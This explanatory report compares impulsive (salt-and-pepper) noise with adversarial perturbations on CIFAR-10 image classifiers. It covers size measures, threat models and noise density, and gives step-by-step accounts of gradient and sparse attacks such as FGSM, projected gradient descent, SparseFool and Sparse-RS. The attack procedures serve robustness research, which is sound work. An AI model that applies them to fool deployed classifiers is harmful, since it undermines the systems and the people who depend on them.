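# Impulsive noise and adversarial perturbations in image classification

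## Images, classifiers and the ways an input can be changed

Impulsive noise, or salt-and-pepper noise, is damage to a digital image in which randomly chosen pixel values each change to the lowest or highest value available. Faulty sensors and transmission errors can cause it. An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone computes to make a particular image classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, give a wrong answer. Both cause errors by altering the numbers that the classifier takes as input.

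### Images as arrays of numbers

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. Each number is usually an eight-bit integer from 0 to 255. Researchers commonly divide by 255 so every value lies between 0 and 1. A strong red pixel stored as (204, 51, 51) becomes (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), black is (0, 0, 0) and white is (1, 1, 1). In this report, an entry is one colour value of one pixel.

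*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats an image of h by w pixels as a list of numbers, with hw entries if the image is grey and 3hw if it is in colour. A colour image with 32 pixels on each side has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries. With these entries as coordinates, the image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and any change to the image moves it to another point. Every entry must stay between 0 and 1, so an entry of 0.4 can rise by at most 0.6 and fall by at most 0.4.

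### From scores to a label

A classifier for ten classes computes ten scores from the image's entries and returns the class with the highest score. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, write this as k̂(x) = argmax f_k(x), where x is the image, f_k(x) is the score of class k, and argmax picks the k with the highest score. Many networks end with softmax, a function that rescales the raw scores to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not change which class the classifier returns.

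Most classifiers in this literature belong to one of two families. A convolutional network slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the entries under the filter at each position. Further layers repeat the operation on the results, so later layers combine information from larger regions. The last layer produces the class scores. The residual network, or ResNet, is a common convolutional design that adds the input of each block of layers to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train.

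*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and converts each patch into a vector. It processes the vectors as a sequence in which every patch can influence every other. A convolutional network has the importance of neighbouring pixels built into each layer, whereas a vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. The vision transformer therefore did somewhat worse than ResNets of similar size when the training set was of moderate size, but matched or outperformed them after training on 14 million to 300 million images.

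For either family, the input space divides into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary is where the regions meet. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the set of inputs at which two or more classes tie for the highest score. Suppose a classifier with three classes scores an image 0.45 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.15 for frog, and so labels it "cat". If a change to the image moves the scores to 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, the image is on the boundary between cat and dog, and another small change can make the label "dog".

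An input is on a decision boundary only if two or more classes tie for the highest score. If the scores are cat 0.60, dog 0.20 and frog 0.20, dog and frog are equal, but no small change in the scores can alter the answer. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) also states that an equality between two classes that are not the highest is not an active decision boundary. Fawzi and colleagues also use a looser definition, the pairwise boundary, which is the set of inputs where two given classes have equal scores, whatever the scores of the other classes. It is convenient because proofs can treat one pair of classes at a time.

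*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) gives another definition, in which a point is part of the boundary if an arbitrarily small perturbation can switch the prediction there. When a classifier labels an image correctly but mislabels a copy damaged by noise or an attack, the damage has moved the image across the boundary, out of the region of its true class.

### CIFAR-10 and clean accuracy

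CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 labelled colour photographs, each 32 × 32 pixels, that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton selected from the 80 million tiny images dataset. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, its developers at the University of Toronto made it in 2009 to evaluate generative models, which produce images, and it then became a widely used benchmark for classification. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, "automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks.

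Of the 60,000 images, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing, with 1,000 test images in each class. Random guessing is therefore right about 10% of the time, and answering "frog" for every image is right exactly 10% of the time. An accuracy near 10% on damaged images means the classifier has effectively stopped recognising them. An attacker can push accuracy even lower by computing changes designed to cause an error on every image.

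Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. A clean accuracy of 93% on CIFAR-10 means that it labels 9,300 of the 10,000 test images correctly. Papers often report the test error instead, which is 100% minus the clean accuracy. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, the 2015 paper on ResNets, reports CIFAR-10 test errors of 8.75% for a 20-layer network and 6.97% for a 56-layer network, which correspond to clean accuracies of 91.25% and 93.03%.

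People do not score 100% on these images either. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Ho-Phuoc, 2018) reports an average accuracy of 93.91% for sixty students who each classified 1,000 test images, so that each of the 10,000 images in the test set was labelled by six people. The students had no time limit and could first study as many training images as they liked. The best convolutional network in the comparison reached 96.96%. Two years later, Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported 99.50% for their largest vision transformer.

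Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 has little room left to rise, but researchers still use the dataset to test robustness, and its images are small enough that they can repeat an experiment many times. For example, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) used it in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* to study training on noisy images, including images with salt-and-pepper noise, and ran each experiment ten times per noise level. Their 18-layer ResNet has a clean accuracy of about 93%, which is ordinary for such experiments but well below the record. This gap matters when comparing results across papers.

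### L0, L2 and L∞ size

Comparing random damage with chosen damage requires a measure of how large a change is. Carlini and Wagner list three widely used measures. Let x be the original image and x′ the altered one.

- L0 size is the number of places where x and x′ differ.
- L2 size is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points: take the difference in each entry, square it, add up the squares and take the square root.
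- L∞ size (read "L-infinity") is the largest difference in any single entry.

For example, a grey image of four pixels might have the entries (0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9). Changing the second entry from 0.4 to 1 gives the differences (0, 0.6, 0, 0). The L0 size of this change is 1, because one entry has changed. Its L2 size is √(0² + 0.6² + 0² + 0²) = 0.6, and its L∞ size is also 0.6. Raising each of the four original entries by 0.1 instead gives an L0 size of 4, an L2 size of √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2, and an L∞ size of 0.1. The second change is four times as large as the first by L0 size but one sixth as large by L∞ size.

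The disagreement becomes extreme in an image with thousands of entries, as these calculations for a CIFAR-10 image show.

| Change | L0 size | L2 size | L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One black pixel turned white | 1 pixel, or 3 entries | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 1 |
| Every entry shifted by 0.03 | 1,024 pixels, or 3,072 entries | 0.03 × √3,072 ≈ 1.66 | 0.03 |

The two changes have almost the same L2 size, but one is a white dot on a dark background and the other is a faint shift across the whole picture. An attacker with a strict limit on L∞ size can alter every pixel slightly but cannot turn a black pixel white. A strict limit on L0 size instead lets the attacker change a handful of pixels by any amount. At low densities, impulsive noise resembles an L0-limited change, since it leaves most of the image alone and alters the rest drastically.

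Researchers count L0 size in two ways. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and a pixel counts as changed if any of its three colour values differs. *Foolbox* (2017), a software toolbox for testing the robustness of classifiers, counts each colour value that differs. A single pixel that goes from black to white therefore has an L0 size of 1 by the first method and 3 by the second. The other two measures also depend on the scale of the colour values. If the scale runs from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the same pixel has an L∞ size of 255 instead of 1.

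Fawzi and colleagues measure an image's distance to the decision boundary by the L2 size of the smallest change that alters its label. None of the three measures fully captures how different two pictures look to a person. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this, but use them because earlier researchers had used them and considered them reasonable approximations.

### Threat models, white-box and black-box

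A size limit is one part of a threat model, which sets out what is assumed about an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities (what the attacker may change, and by how much) and knowledge of the classifier. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). For images, the capabilities are usually defined by a limit on one of the three sizes, because a small enough change should leave the true class as it was. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the label "dog" would be correct.

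A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and all its learned weights, and can therefore calculate how each score would respond to a small change in each entry. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the classifier but may be able to submit images and observe the answers. Some researchers call the cases in between "grey-box". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper on flawed defences, lists what a defender might reveal or keep secret: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data, any randomness the classifier uses, and whether outsiders may query it.

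Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, even though companies can keep their weights private. They follow the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even if its design becomes known. A classifier that withstands every white-box attack within some limit also withstands every black-box attack within that limit, but the converse is not true. Secrecy also gives limited protection because, as Carlini and Wagner point out, an attacker who can only query a classifier can train a substitute on its answers, attack the substitute, and use the resulting images against the original.

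An attack result is clear only when its threat model is stated. For example, an experiment can test whether a classifier resists an attacker who knows its weights, may set any five pixels of a CIFAR-10 image to any colour, and succeeds with any wrong label. A classifier that resists this attacker may still fail against one who may instead shift every entry by 0.03. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, states more generally that success rates cannot be directly compared across threat models or objectives.

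Size limits of this kind are also a simplification, since a real attacker does not have to follow them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the limits, arguing that a classifier that fails even under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

Impulsive noise is random and does not depend on the classifier. Researchers test a classifier's response to it by corrupting images at random many times and counting the errors, but this can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, where a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. An attacker instead searches for the failure directly. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, an empirical study from 2020, describes a related puzzle: the existence of adversarial examples indicates that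 most natural images lie near the decision boundary, yet deep networks tend to be rather robust to random noise.

If no attacker can cause an error within a given limit, then no random damage within that limit can cause one either. It is far less certain that a classifier that succeeds on randomly damaged images will also succeed against someone who chooses the damage, though people may be tempted to conclude this from a good result on noisy images.

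## What impulsive noise is

The standard model of impulsive noise has one parameter, the noise density p. On a scale from 0 to 1, each entry x independently becomes

- 0 with probability p/2 (a "pepper" value),
- 1 with probability p/2 (a "salt" value),
- or stays at x with probability 1 − p.

*Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017) gives this formula for colour images, with 255 instead of 1 because it uses the eight-bit scale. On the 0-to-1 scale with p = 0.05, an entry of 0.8 has a 2.5% chance of becoming 0, a 2.5% chance of becoming 1 and a 95% chance of staying the same. The chances are the same for an entry of 0.1, because they do not depend on the original value.

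*A Review Paper* (2015), a survey of noise models in image processing, lists faulty memory and errors in digitising an image as physical causes, besides faulty sensors and transmission errors. Real damage follows the model only roughly. A dead sensor element spoils the same place in every photograph, whereas in the model the affected places change each time. A transmission error also need not produce an extreme value. If it flips one bit of the eight-bit value 100, the result is 228 when the highest bit is flipped and 101 when the lowest is.

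Other models therefore allow more than two replacement values. *Fast restoration of natural images corrupted by high-density impulse noise* (2011) distinguishes "fixed-valued" salt-and-pepper noise from random-valued impulse noise, in which a replaced pixel can take other values. It also describes a model in which the replacements fall in narrow ranges at the two ends of the scale, and a general one with any set of values and unequal probabilities. Random-valued noise usually draws the new value uniformly from the whole range, so some replacements are close to the original and hard to spot.

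### Gaussian and heavy-tailed noise

Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to every entry, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Any result below 0 or above 1 is then clipped to the nearer end of the scale. Nearly every entry changes, but usually only slightly. With a standard deviation of 0.1, about two thirds of the added numbers are smaller than 0.1 in size, and only about one in 16,000 exceeds 0.4.

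An entry that is 0.75 after mild Gaussian noise was probably near 0.75 before. When impulsive noise replaces an entry, the new value gives no information about the old one. *Convolutional Neural Network with Median Layers for Denoising Salt-and-Pepper Contaminations* (2019) describes such noise as erasing the signal at the places it hits. The remaining entries keep their exact values, and if a photograph has few pure black or white values of its own, a program can often tell which entries are damaged.

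Engineers also use "impulsive" in a wider sense, for any noise in which large jumps are much more frequent than a bell curve allows. A standard model for this is the family of α-stable distributions, which Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023), in *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*, use to generate noise for training classifiers. Most of these distributions have no simple formula for their density, so mathematicians define them through the characteristic function, a Fourier transform that fixes the whole distribution. For the symmetric members of the family it is

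φ(t) = exp(iδt − γ|t|^α).

Here δ sets the centre, γ sets the spread, and α, which is greater than 0 and at most 2, sets how heavy the tails are. The distribution is Gaussian at α = 2 and Cauchy at α = 1. For every α below 2, the variance is infinite, and the chance of a jump larger than s falls roughly in proportion to s^(−α) when s is large, far more slowly than for a Gaussian. At α = 1 or below, the distribution also has no finite mean. Cauchy noise with δ = 0 and γ = 0.1 moves an entry by more than 1, the full width of the scale, about 6% of the time, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 practically never does.

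The generalised central limit theorem is the theoretical reason for choosing the α-stable family. Under the ordinary theorem, the sum of many independent disturbances approaches a Gaussian if each disturbance has finite variance. Without that condition, suitably rescaled sums of independent, identically distributed disturbances can still converge to a fixed distribution, which must be α-stable. Yuan and colleagues cite uses of the model for switching noise on telephone lines, for laser gyroscopes and for communication over power lines.

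Salt-and-pepper noise is not α-stable, because it can never change a pixel value by more than 1, but heavy-tailed noise looks similar once it is clipped to an image's range. Yuan and colleagues clip their noisy images to the range from 0 to 1, so any value outside that range becomes exactly 0 or 1. The clipped images have slight noise everywhere, with salt-and-pepper noise on top. When α was below 0.5, they found that about a third of the values in their images were clipped, and they excluded those settings as unreliable.

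### Two meanings of the density p

Papers use the symbol p for two different procedures. The formula of Hosseini and colleagues indexes each entry by row, column and colour, so noise can change a pixel's red value and leave its green and blue values intact. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) instead assigns one value to all the colour channels of a pixel. The two procedures are the same for greyscale images, where each pixel has a single entry.

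The two procedures look different in colour. Whole-pixel noise can only turn the red pixel (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) black or white. Entry noise that hits just one of its values might turn it into (0, 0.2, 0.2), a dark teal, or (0.8, 1, 0.2), a yellowish green. Entry noise can make a pixel fully black or white only by setting all three values to 0 or all three to 1, which at p = 0.05 happens to about one pixel in every 31 CIFAR-10 images.

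Entry noise also affects more pixels than whole-pixel noise at the same density. A pixel is unaffected by entry noise only if none of its three values is replaced, which has probability (1 − p)³. At p = 0.05, entry noise replaces at least one value in 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% of pixels, or about 146 of the 1,024, while whole-pixel noise affects 5%, or about 51.

| Density p | Entries replaced, either procedure | Pixels hit, entry by entry | Pixels hit, whole pixels |
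|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 154 | 146 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 307 | 278 | 102 |
| 0.2 | 614 | 500 | 205 |

These are averages for a CIFAR-10 image. Whole-pixel noise affects fewer pixels but replaces three entries in each, so both procedures replace the same number of entries on average. Anyone comparing two papers at "5% noise" therefore has to check which procedure each used.

The usual robustness benchmark seems to replace single entries. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), which introduced it, describes its impulse noise as a colour analogue of salt-and-pepper noise. In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) wrote their own version that replaces each entry independently, and they report that it gives the same results as the benchmark's CIFAR-10 images. The formula in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues has indices for row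 and column but none for colour, so it doesn't show whether their noise replaces single entries. Their densities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 could mean any of the pixel counts in the table.

A smaller ambiguity is whether p covers black and white pixels together. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues define it as the total, so p = 0.1 means 5% pepper and 5% salt. The visual question answering benchmark describes the two extreme values as each occurring with probability p, which, read literally, makes the total 2p.

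### The size of the change on a CIFAR-10 image

At p = 0.05, impulsive noise replaces 0.05 × 3,072 ≈ 154 entries per image on average. The standard deviation is about 12, so most images have between 130 and 178 replaced entries. Slightly fewer change value, because an entry that is already 0 may be replaced with 0.

The L2 size depends on how far each replaced entry moves. An entry x moves by x if it goes to 0 and by 1 − x if it goes to 1, each with probability one half, so its mean squared change is

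½x² + ½(1 − x)² = ¼ + (x − ½)².

If the values in the image are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of this expression is 1/3. The expected squared length of the whole change is then 154/3 ≈ 51, so the L2 size is √51 ≈ 7.2. At p = 0.2, four times as many entries are replaced, which doubles the L2 size to about 14.3.

The uneven spread of values in real photographs has little effect on the size of salt-and-pepper noise. The mean squared change to a replaced entry ranges from 1/4 if the entry was mid-grey to 1/2 if it was black or white, so the typical L2 size at p = 0.05 is between 6.2 and 8.8. Random-valued noise is somewhat smaller, with a mean squared change of 1/6 and an L2 size of about 5.1 if the original and new values are both spread evenly.

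The L∞ size is close to 1, because at least one of the 154 replaced entries will almost certainly be a dark value turned white or a bright value turned black. The only exception is an image with little contrast. If every entry were 0.5, for example, the largest change would be 0.5.

Adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10 are usually far smaller. Two common limits are an L2 size of 0.5 and an L∞ size of 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing every entry by the full L∞ limit gives an L2 size of 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, the largest possible under that limit.

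| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | L2 size | L∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive noise, p = 0.05 | about 7.2 | close to 1 |
| Impulsive noise, p = 0.2 | about 14.3 | close to 1 |
| Adversarial limit on L2 | at most 0.5 | at most 0.5 |
| Adversarial limit on L∞ | at most 1.74 | at most 0.031 |

At p = 0.05, the noise has an L2 norm about 14 times the L2 limit and about four times that of the longest change within the L∞ limit. Replacing a single entry typically produces a change with an L2 norm of √(1/3) ≈ 0.58, which already exceeds the L2 limit of 0.5. Ordinary salt-and-pepper noise is almost always outside both limits, so a proof that a classifier withstands every perturbation within either limit does not cover it.

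Gaussian noise can have this same L2 size without changing any entry by a large amount. Ignoring clipping, a standard deviation of 0.13 on every entry gives an L2 size of about 7.2.

### The loss of contrast

Impulsive noise is random, but its average effect is not zero. Multiplying each possible value of an entry by its probability gives the expected value

0 × p/2 + 1 × p/2 + x(1 − p) = (1 − p)x + p/2.

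The expected value equals ½ + (1 − p)(x − ½), so on average the noise moves every entry towards mid-grey and multiplies its distance from mid-grey by 1 − p. If two neighbouring entries are 0.2 and 0.8 and p = 0.2, their expected values are 0.26 and 0.74, and the difference between them falls from 0.6 to 0.48. Averaging thousands of noisy copies of one photograph would therefore give a sharp picture with less contrast. Gaussian noise doesn't change the expected values before clipping, because the added numbers average to zero. Clipping slightly raises the average for very dark entries and lowers it for very bright ones.

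Cohen and Gilmore also test a blend of the image with uniform noise, and write that this blend lowers the contrast while impulse noise does not. That is true of the surviving entries, which keep their exact values, but impulse noise does lower the contrast of the average.

This fading is a small part of the noise, and almost all of the squared length comes from the scatter of isolated black and white values. The expected shift of an entry is p(½ − x). If values are spread evenly over the scale, the expected shift across all 3,072 entries has an L2 length of 16p, which is 0.8 at p = 0.05 and 3.2 at p = 0.2. Its squared length is only p/4 of the noise's expected squared length, or about 1% at the lower density and 5% at the higher. Even at p = 0.05, the fading is longer than the usual adversarial limit of 0.5, but its direction is not chosen to cause an error.

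### Isolated extremes under small filters

A common filter in a convolutional network covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 entries. At p = 0.05, the filter covers at least one replaced entry in 1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 75% of its positions. With whole-pixel noise, the share is 1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%. The filter covers each pixel away from the border at nine positions, so a damaged pixel there alters nine of the filter's outputs.

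The effect on a filter's output depends on its weights. Suppose every entry in a grey patch is 0.4, and one entry changes to white, with a value of 1. If a filter averages the nine values in its window, its output rises only from 0.4 to about 0.47. A filter that detects fine detail might instead multiply the centre by 8 and each of its eight neighbours by −1. Its output is 0 on the undamaged patch and 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 when the white speck is at the centre. This filter responds less strongly to a real edge with the same contrast, since its output on the dark side of a straight edge between regions at 0.4 and 1 has a magnitude of only 1.8.

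Unlike filters written by hand, networks learn their own weights, and experiments show that some networks are very sensitive to specks. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) trained two convolutional networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 images with salt-and-pepper noise, giving each class its own noise density between 0.03 and 0.06. Both networks were almost perfect on test images with the density of their class. Swapping the densities between classes reduced accuracy to chance or below, and removing the noise reduced it to near chance. The networks had learned to classify images mostly by the noise rather than the object. In another experiment, a single pixel whose position and colour depended on the class produced a similar result.

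Training rewarded these networks for using the specks, because the noise indicated the correct label. The experiment shows that convolutional networks can detect small differences in noise density that people find hard to see. It does not show how a network trained only on clean images responds to noise.

Malhotra and colleagues suspected that their networks were relying on very fine detail. To test this, they replaced the first layer of one network with fixed Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a given width and direction. The filters were 31 pixels across, and the researchers varied the width of the stripes. Once one light and one dark stripe together spanned four or five pixels, accuracy hardly depended on which density an image had. This fits their explanation, but accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell from about 95% to about 70%, perhaps partly because the new network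 had no colour information. Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021) also report, in *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*, that fixed Gabor filters made networks more tolerant of noise.

Cohen and Gilmore have more direct evidence on networks trained without noise. They mixed a locally averaged copy of each layer's input into its output, which weakens isolated values. In a small convolutional network, this raised accuracy under noise from 76.4% to between 87.2% and 90.9%, depending on the strength of the averaging. These figures average results for Gaussian noise, impulse noise and shot noise (the graininess that comes from counting light particles), so we can't tell from them how much accuracy improved under salt-and-pepper noise alone.

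Networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 images therefore plausibly fail under impulsive noise because their first filters turn specks into false edges and textures, but this is still a conjecture. The loss of contrast could also contribute, although it is only 5% at p = 0.05. An experiment could separate the two effects by multiplying the contrast of clean images by 1 − p, without adding specks, and comparing the errors with those on noisy images.

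## Adversarial perturbations, and random noise used as an attack

Researchers find adversarial perturbations by optimisation or by search, and define them formally in two ways. One definition asks for the smallest change that alters the label. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, in *SparseFool*, write it as

minimise ‖r‖ subject to k̂(x + r) ≠ k̂(x),

where x is the image, r is the change, k̂ is the class that the classifier returns, and ‖r‖ is the L0, L2 or L∞ size of the change. The other definition fixes a limit ε on the size and asks for the most damaging change within it:

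maximise loss(x + r, y) subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

Here y is the true class, and the loss grows as the classifier's score for the true class falls. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the true class's softmax score. It is 0.11 when the true class scores 0.9 and 2.30 when the true class scores 0.1. Under both definitions, every entry of x + r must stay between 0 and 1.

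If the smallest adversarial perturbation of an image has an L2 size of 0.3, an attacker limited to 0.5 can succeed on that image, but one limited to 0.2 cannot. Knowing the smallest size for every test image would therefore give the robust accuracy at every limit, whereas an attack with a fixed limit tests only one. Attacks on deep networks rarely guarantee that they have found the smallest or most damaging change. Carlini and Wagner treat a successful attack as an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might need a smaller change.

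Finding the smallest change is difficult because the label changes abruptly when the image crosses the decision boundary and stays the same until then. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition on the label with a function f that falls smoothly as the image approaches the target class t. Their preferred version is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t, or zero if that difference is negative. They minimise ‖r‖ + c · f(x + r) and search for the smallest constant c that still produces the wrong label. They tried seven versions of f, and the worst gave perturbations about three times as large as the best, so a weak attack can make a classifier look considerably more robust than it is.

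### The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent

The two best-known attacks use the gradient of the loss, which contains, for each entry of the image, the rate at which the loss changes as that entry increases. A white-box attacker can compute all 3,072 rates for a CIFAR-10 image with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

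x′ = x + ε · sign(∇loss(x, y)).

The attacker computes the gradient ∇loss at the original image, keeps only the sign of each number, and moves each image entry by ε in that direction. The attacker then sets any entry below 0 to 0 and any entry above 1 to 1. Suppose an image has three entries, the gradient is (2, −0.5, 1) and ε is 0.03. The change is (0.03, −0.03, 0.03), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.03 × (2 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.105. No change with an L∞ size of 0.03 has a larger predicted rise, because each entry already contributes as much as the limit allows.

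This version pushes the image away from its true class. Carlini and Wagner give the targeted version, which uses the loss for a chosen wrong class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. They stress that the method is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest perturbation.

The predicted rise is accurate only for small steps, because the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. For an L∞ limit, it works as follows:

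1. Start with r = 0, or with a random change inside the limit.
2. Compute the gradient at the altered image x + r.
3. Add α · sign(∇loss(x + r, y)) to r, where α is a step size smaller than ε.
4. Cut every entry of r back to the range from −ε to ε, and every entry of x + r back to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the steps run out.

Step 4, the projection, keeps the perturbation within its limit. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, an entry that moves in the same direction each time reaches its limit after four updates. A fifth would take it to 10/255, so the projection returns it to 8/255. For an L2 limit, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself instead of its signs, and shortens r to length ε whenever it grows longer. Carlini and Wagner credit the repeated version of the fast gradient sign method to Kurakin and colleagues, who found that it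 gave better results than a single step.

Both methods treat entries as continuous, but an ordinary image file can store only whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner report that rounding rarely spoils a fast gradient sign attack with ε = 0.1 but can undo the much smaller changes their own attacks produce. They therefore round and, if necessary, search nearby whole-number values for one that restores the wrong label. In one extreme case, they made Inception v3, an image classification network, err by changing only the lowest-order bit of the stored values, which moves no entry by more than 1/255 of the full range.

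### Choosing a few pixels

A sparse attack is an adversarial perturbation that can change only a limited number of pixels, but can change each one by any amount. It can look like a few specks of salt-and-pepper noise, but the attacker chooses where the specks go.

Choosing which pixels to change is a hard combinatorial problem. There are about 3.3 × 10²³ ways to pick ten of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Even if each colour value can only be set to 0 or 1, each set of ten pixels has about a billion possible colourings. Testing pixels one by one is not enough, because two pixels that have little effect separately may have a large effect together. Modas and colleagues note that minimising the L0 size is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The gradient of the L0 size doesn't help either, because an entry counts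 as one change whether it moves by 0.001 or by 0.6, so the count is flat almost everywhere and jumps at zero.

The early L0 attack of Carlini and Wagner starts by running their L2 attack with every pixel available. It then estimates how much each pixel contributes to the wrong label, by multiplying the pixel's change by the corresponding gradient, and excludes the pixel that contributes least. The process repeats until the L2 attack fails with the remaining pixels. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner reported a mean of 5.9 changed pixels, probably for the easiest of the nine wrong classes, since they also measured random and hardest targets.

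SparseFool, the method of Modas and colleagues, replaces the count with the sum of the absolute changes, known as the L1 size. Minimising this sum is much easier and tends to concentrate the change in a few entries. The method has four steps:

1. Run DeepFool, a fast attack that looks for a small L2 change, to find a point just across the decision boundary.
2. Compute the direction w that crosses the boundary most directly at that point, and treat the boundary there as flat.
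3. Change the entry with the largest weight in w by the amount needed to reach the flat boundary. If the entry hits 0 or 1 first, leave it there and continue with the next largest.
4. Check the label, and start again from the altered image if it has not changed.

Suppose that w is (0.5, 2, −1) and that the change must add 1.5 to the weighted sum of the entries. The second entry has the largest weight and would have to rise by 0.75 if it alone changed. If its value is 0.6, it can rise by only 0.4 before reaching the maximum of 1, which adds 0.8 to the sum. Lowering the third entry from 0.9 to 0.2 adds the other 0.7, and the first entry stays the same. The approximation works because decision boundaries tend to curve little near natural images, but they are flat only locally, so the method may need several rounds. To finish sooner, Modas and colleagues aim for a point beyond the boundary. On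 CIFAR-10, this point is three times as far from the image as the one DeepFool found.

Keeping pixel values between 0 and 1 is essential. An L1 version of DeepFool without this restriction changed only 0.037% of the pixels and fooled VGG-16, a convolutional network, on almost every image from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But many of the new values were outside this range, and after Modas and colleagues clipped them to it, the success rate fell to 13%.

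SparseFool changed the predicted label of every CIFAR-10 test image on two standard networks. It altered a median of 1.07% of the pixels on one network and 1.27% on the other, or about 11 and 13 of the 1,024 pixels, and took less than a second per image. The older "one-pixel attack", an evolutionary search, needed only about two pixels but took between 100 and 170 seconds per image, so Modas and colleagues could test it on only 100 images.

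They also compared SparseFool with random damage on 4,000 ImageNet images, replacing randomly chosen entries with 0 or 255. In each colour, they replaced the median number of entries that SparseFool had changed. The random replacements changed the label of between 9.6% and 18.2% of the images, depending on the network, while SparseFool changed the label of every image. The match is imperfect, since an image that needed more changes than the median received fewer in the random version. But the number of changed entries can't explain such a wide gap, so most of it must come from the choice of entries and values.

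### Newer sparse attacks and search without gradients

*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) replaces the count of changed entries with an approximation that gradient methods can use. This is the sum of r²/(r² + σ) over all entries, where r is the change to an entry and σ = 0.001. An entry that changes by 0.5 adds 0.996 to the sum, while one that changes by 0.01 adds only 0.09. After each gradient step, the method sets changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the image is misclassified and lowers it otherwise. On a standard CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78%, the median perturbation changed 5 of the 3,072 entries. With at most 24 changed entries, 99.2% of the test images were misclassified, including those that the network already got wrong.

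Five changed entries can lie in as few as two pixels or as many as five, so this median is not directly comparable with a count of pixels. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares attacks that select single entries with attacks that select whole pixels. The first kind changes fewer entries, and the second changes fewer pixels.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes Sparse-RS, short for sparse random search, an attack that needs no gradients. The attacker picks k pixels at random, where k is the budget, and gives them random values. At each step, the attacker swaps some of these pixels for others chosen at random, and sets each colour value of the new pixels to 0 or 1 at random. If the loss falls, the attacker keeps the swap, and otherwise undoes it. The loss is usually the margin, the score of the true class minus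 the highest other score, so the attack succeeds when the margin drops below zero. With k = 10, the search begins by swapping eight pixels at a time and ends by swapping one.

The new pixels have the same extreme values as impulsive noise that replaces single entries, so random noise could in principle produce exactly the same picture. At a density of 1%, such noise replaces about 31 entries on average, close to the 30 in ten whole pixels. The chance that it produces one particular set of 30 replacements and no others is roughly 1 in 10⁸². Many other patterns may also cause an error, so the chance of some error is far higher, but a search that uses the classifier's scores does not rely on chance alone to find such a pattern.

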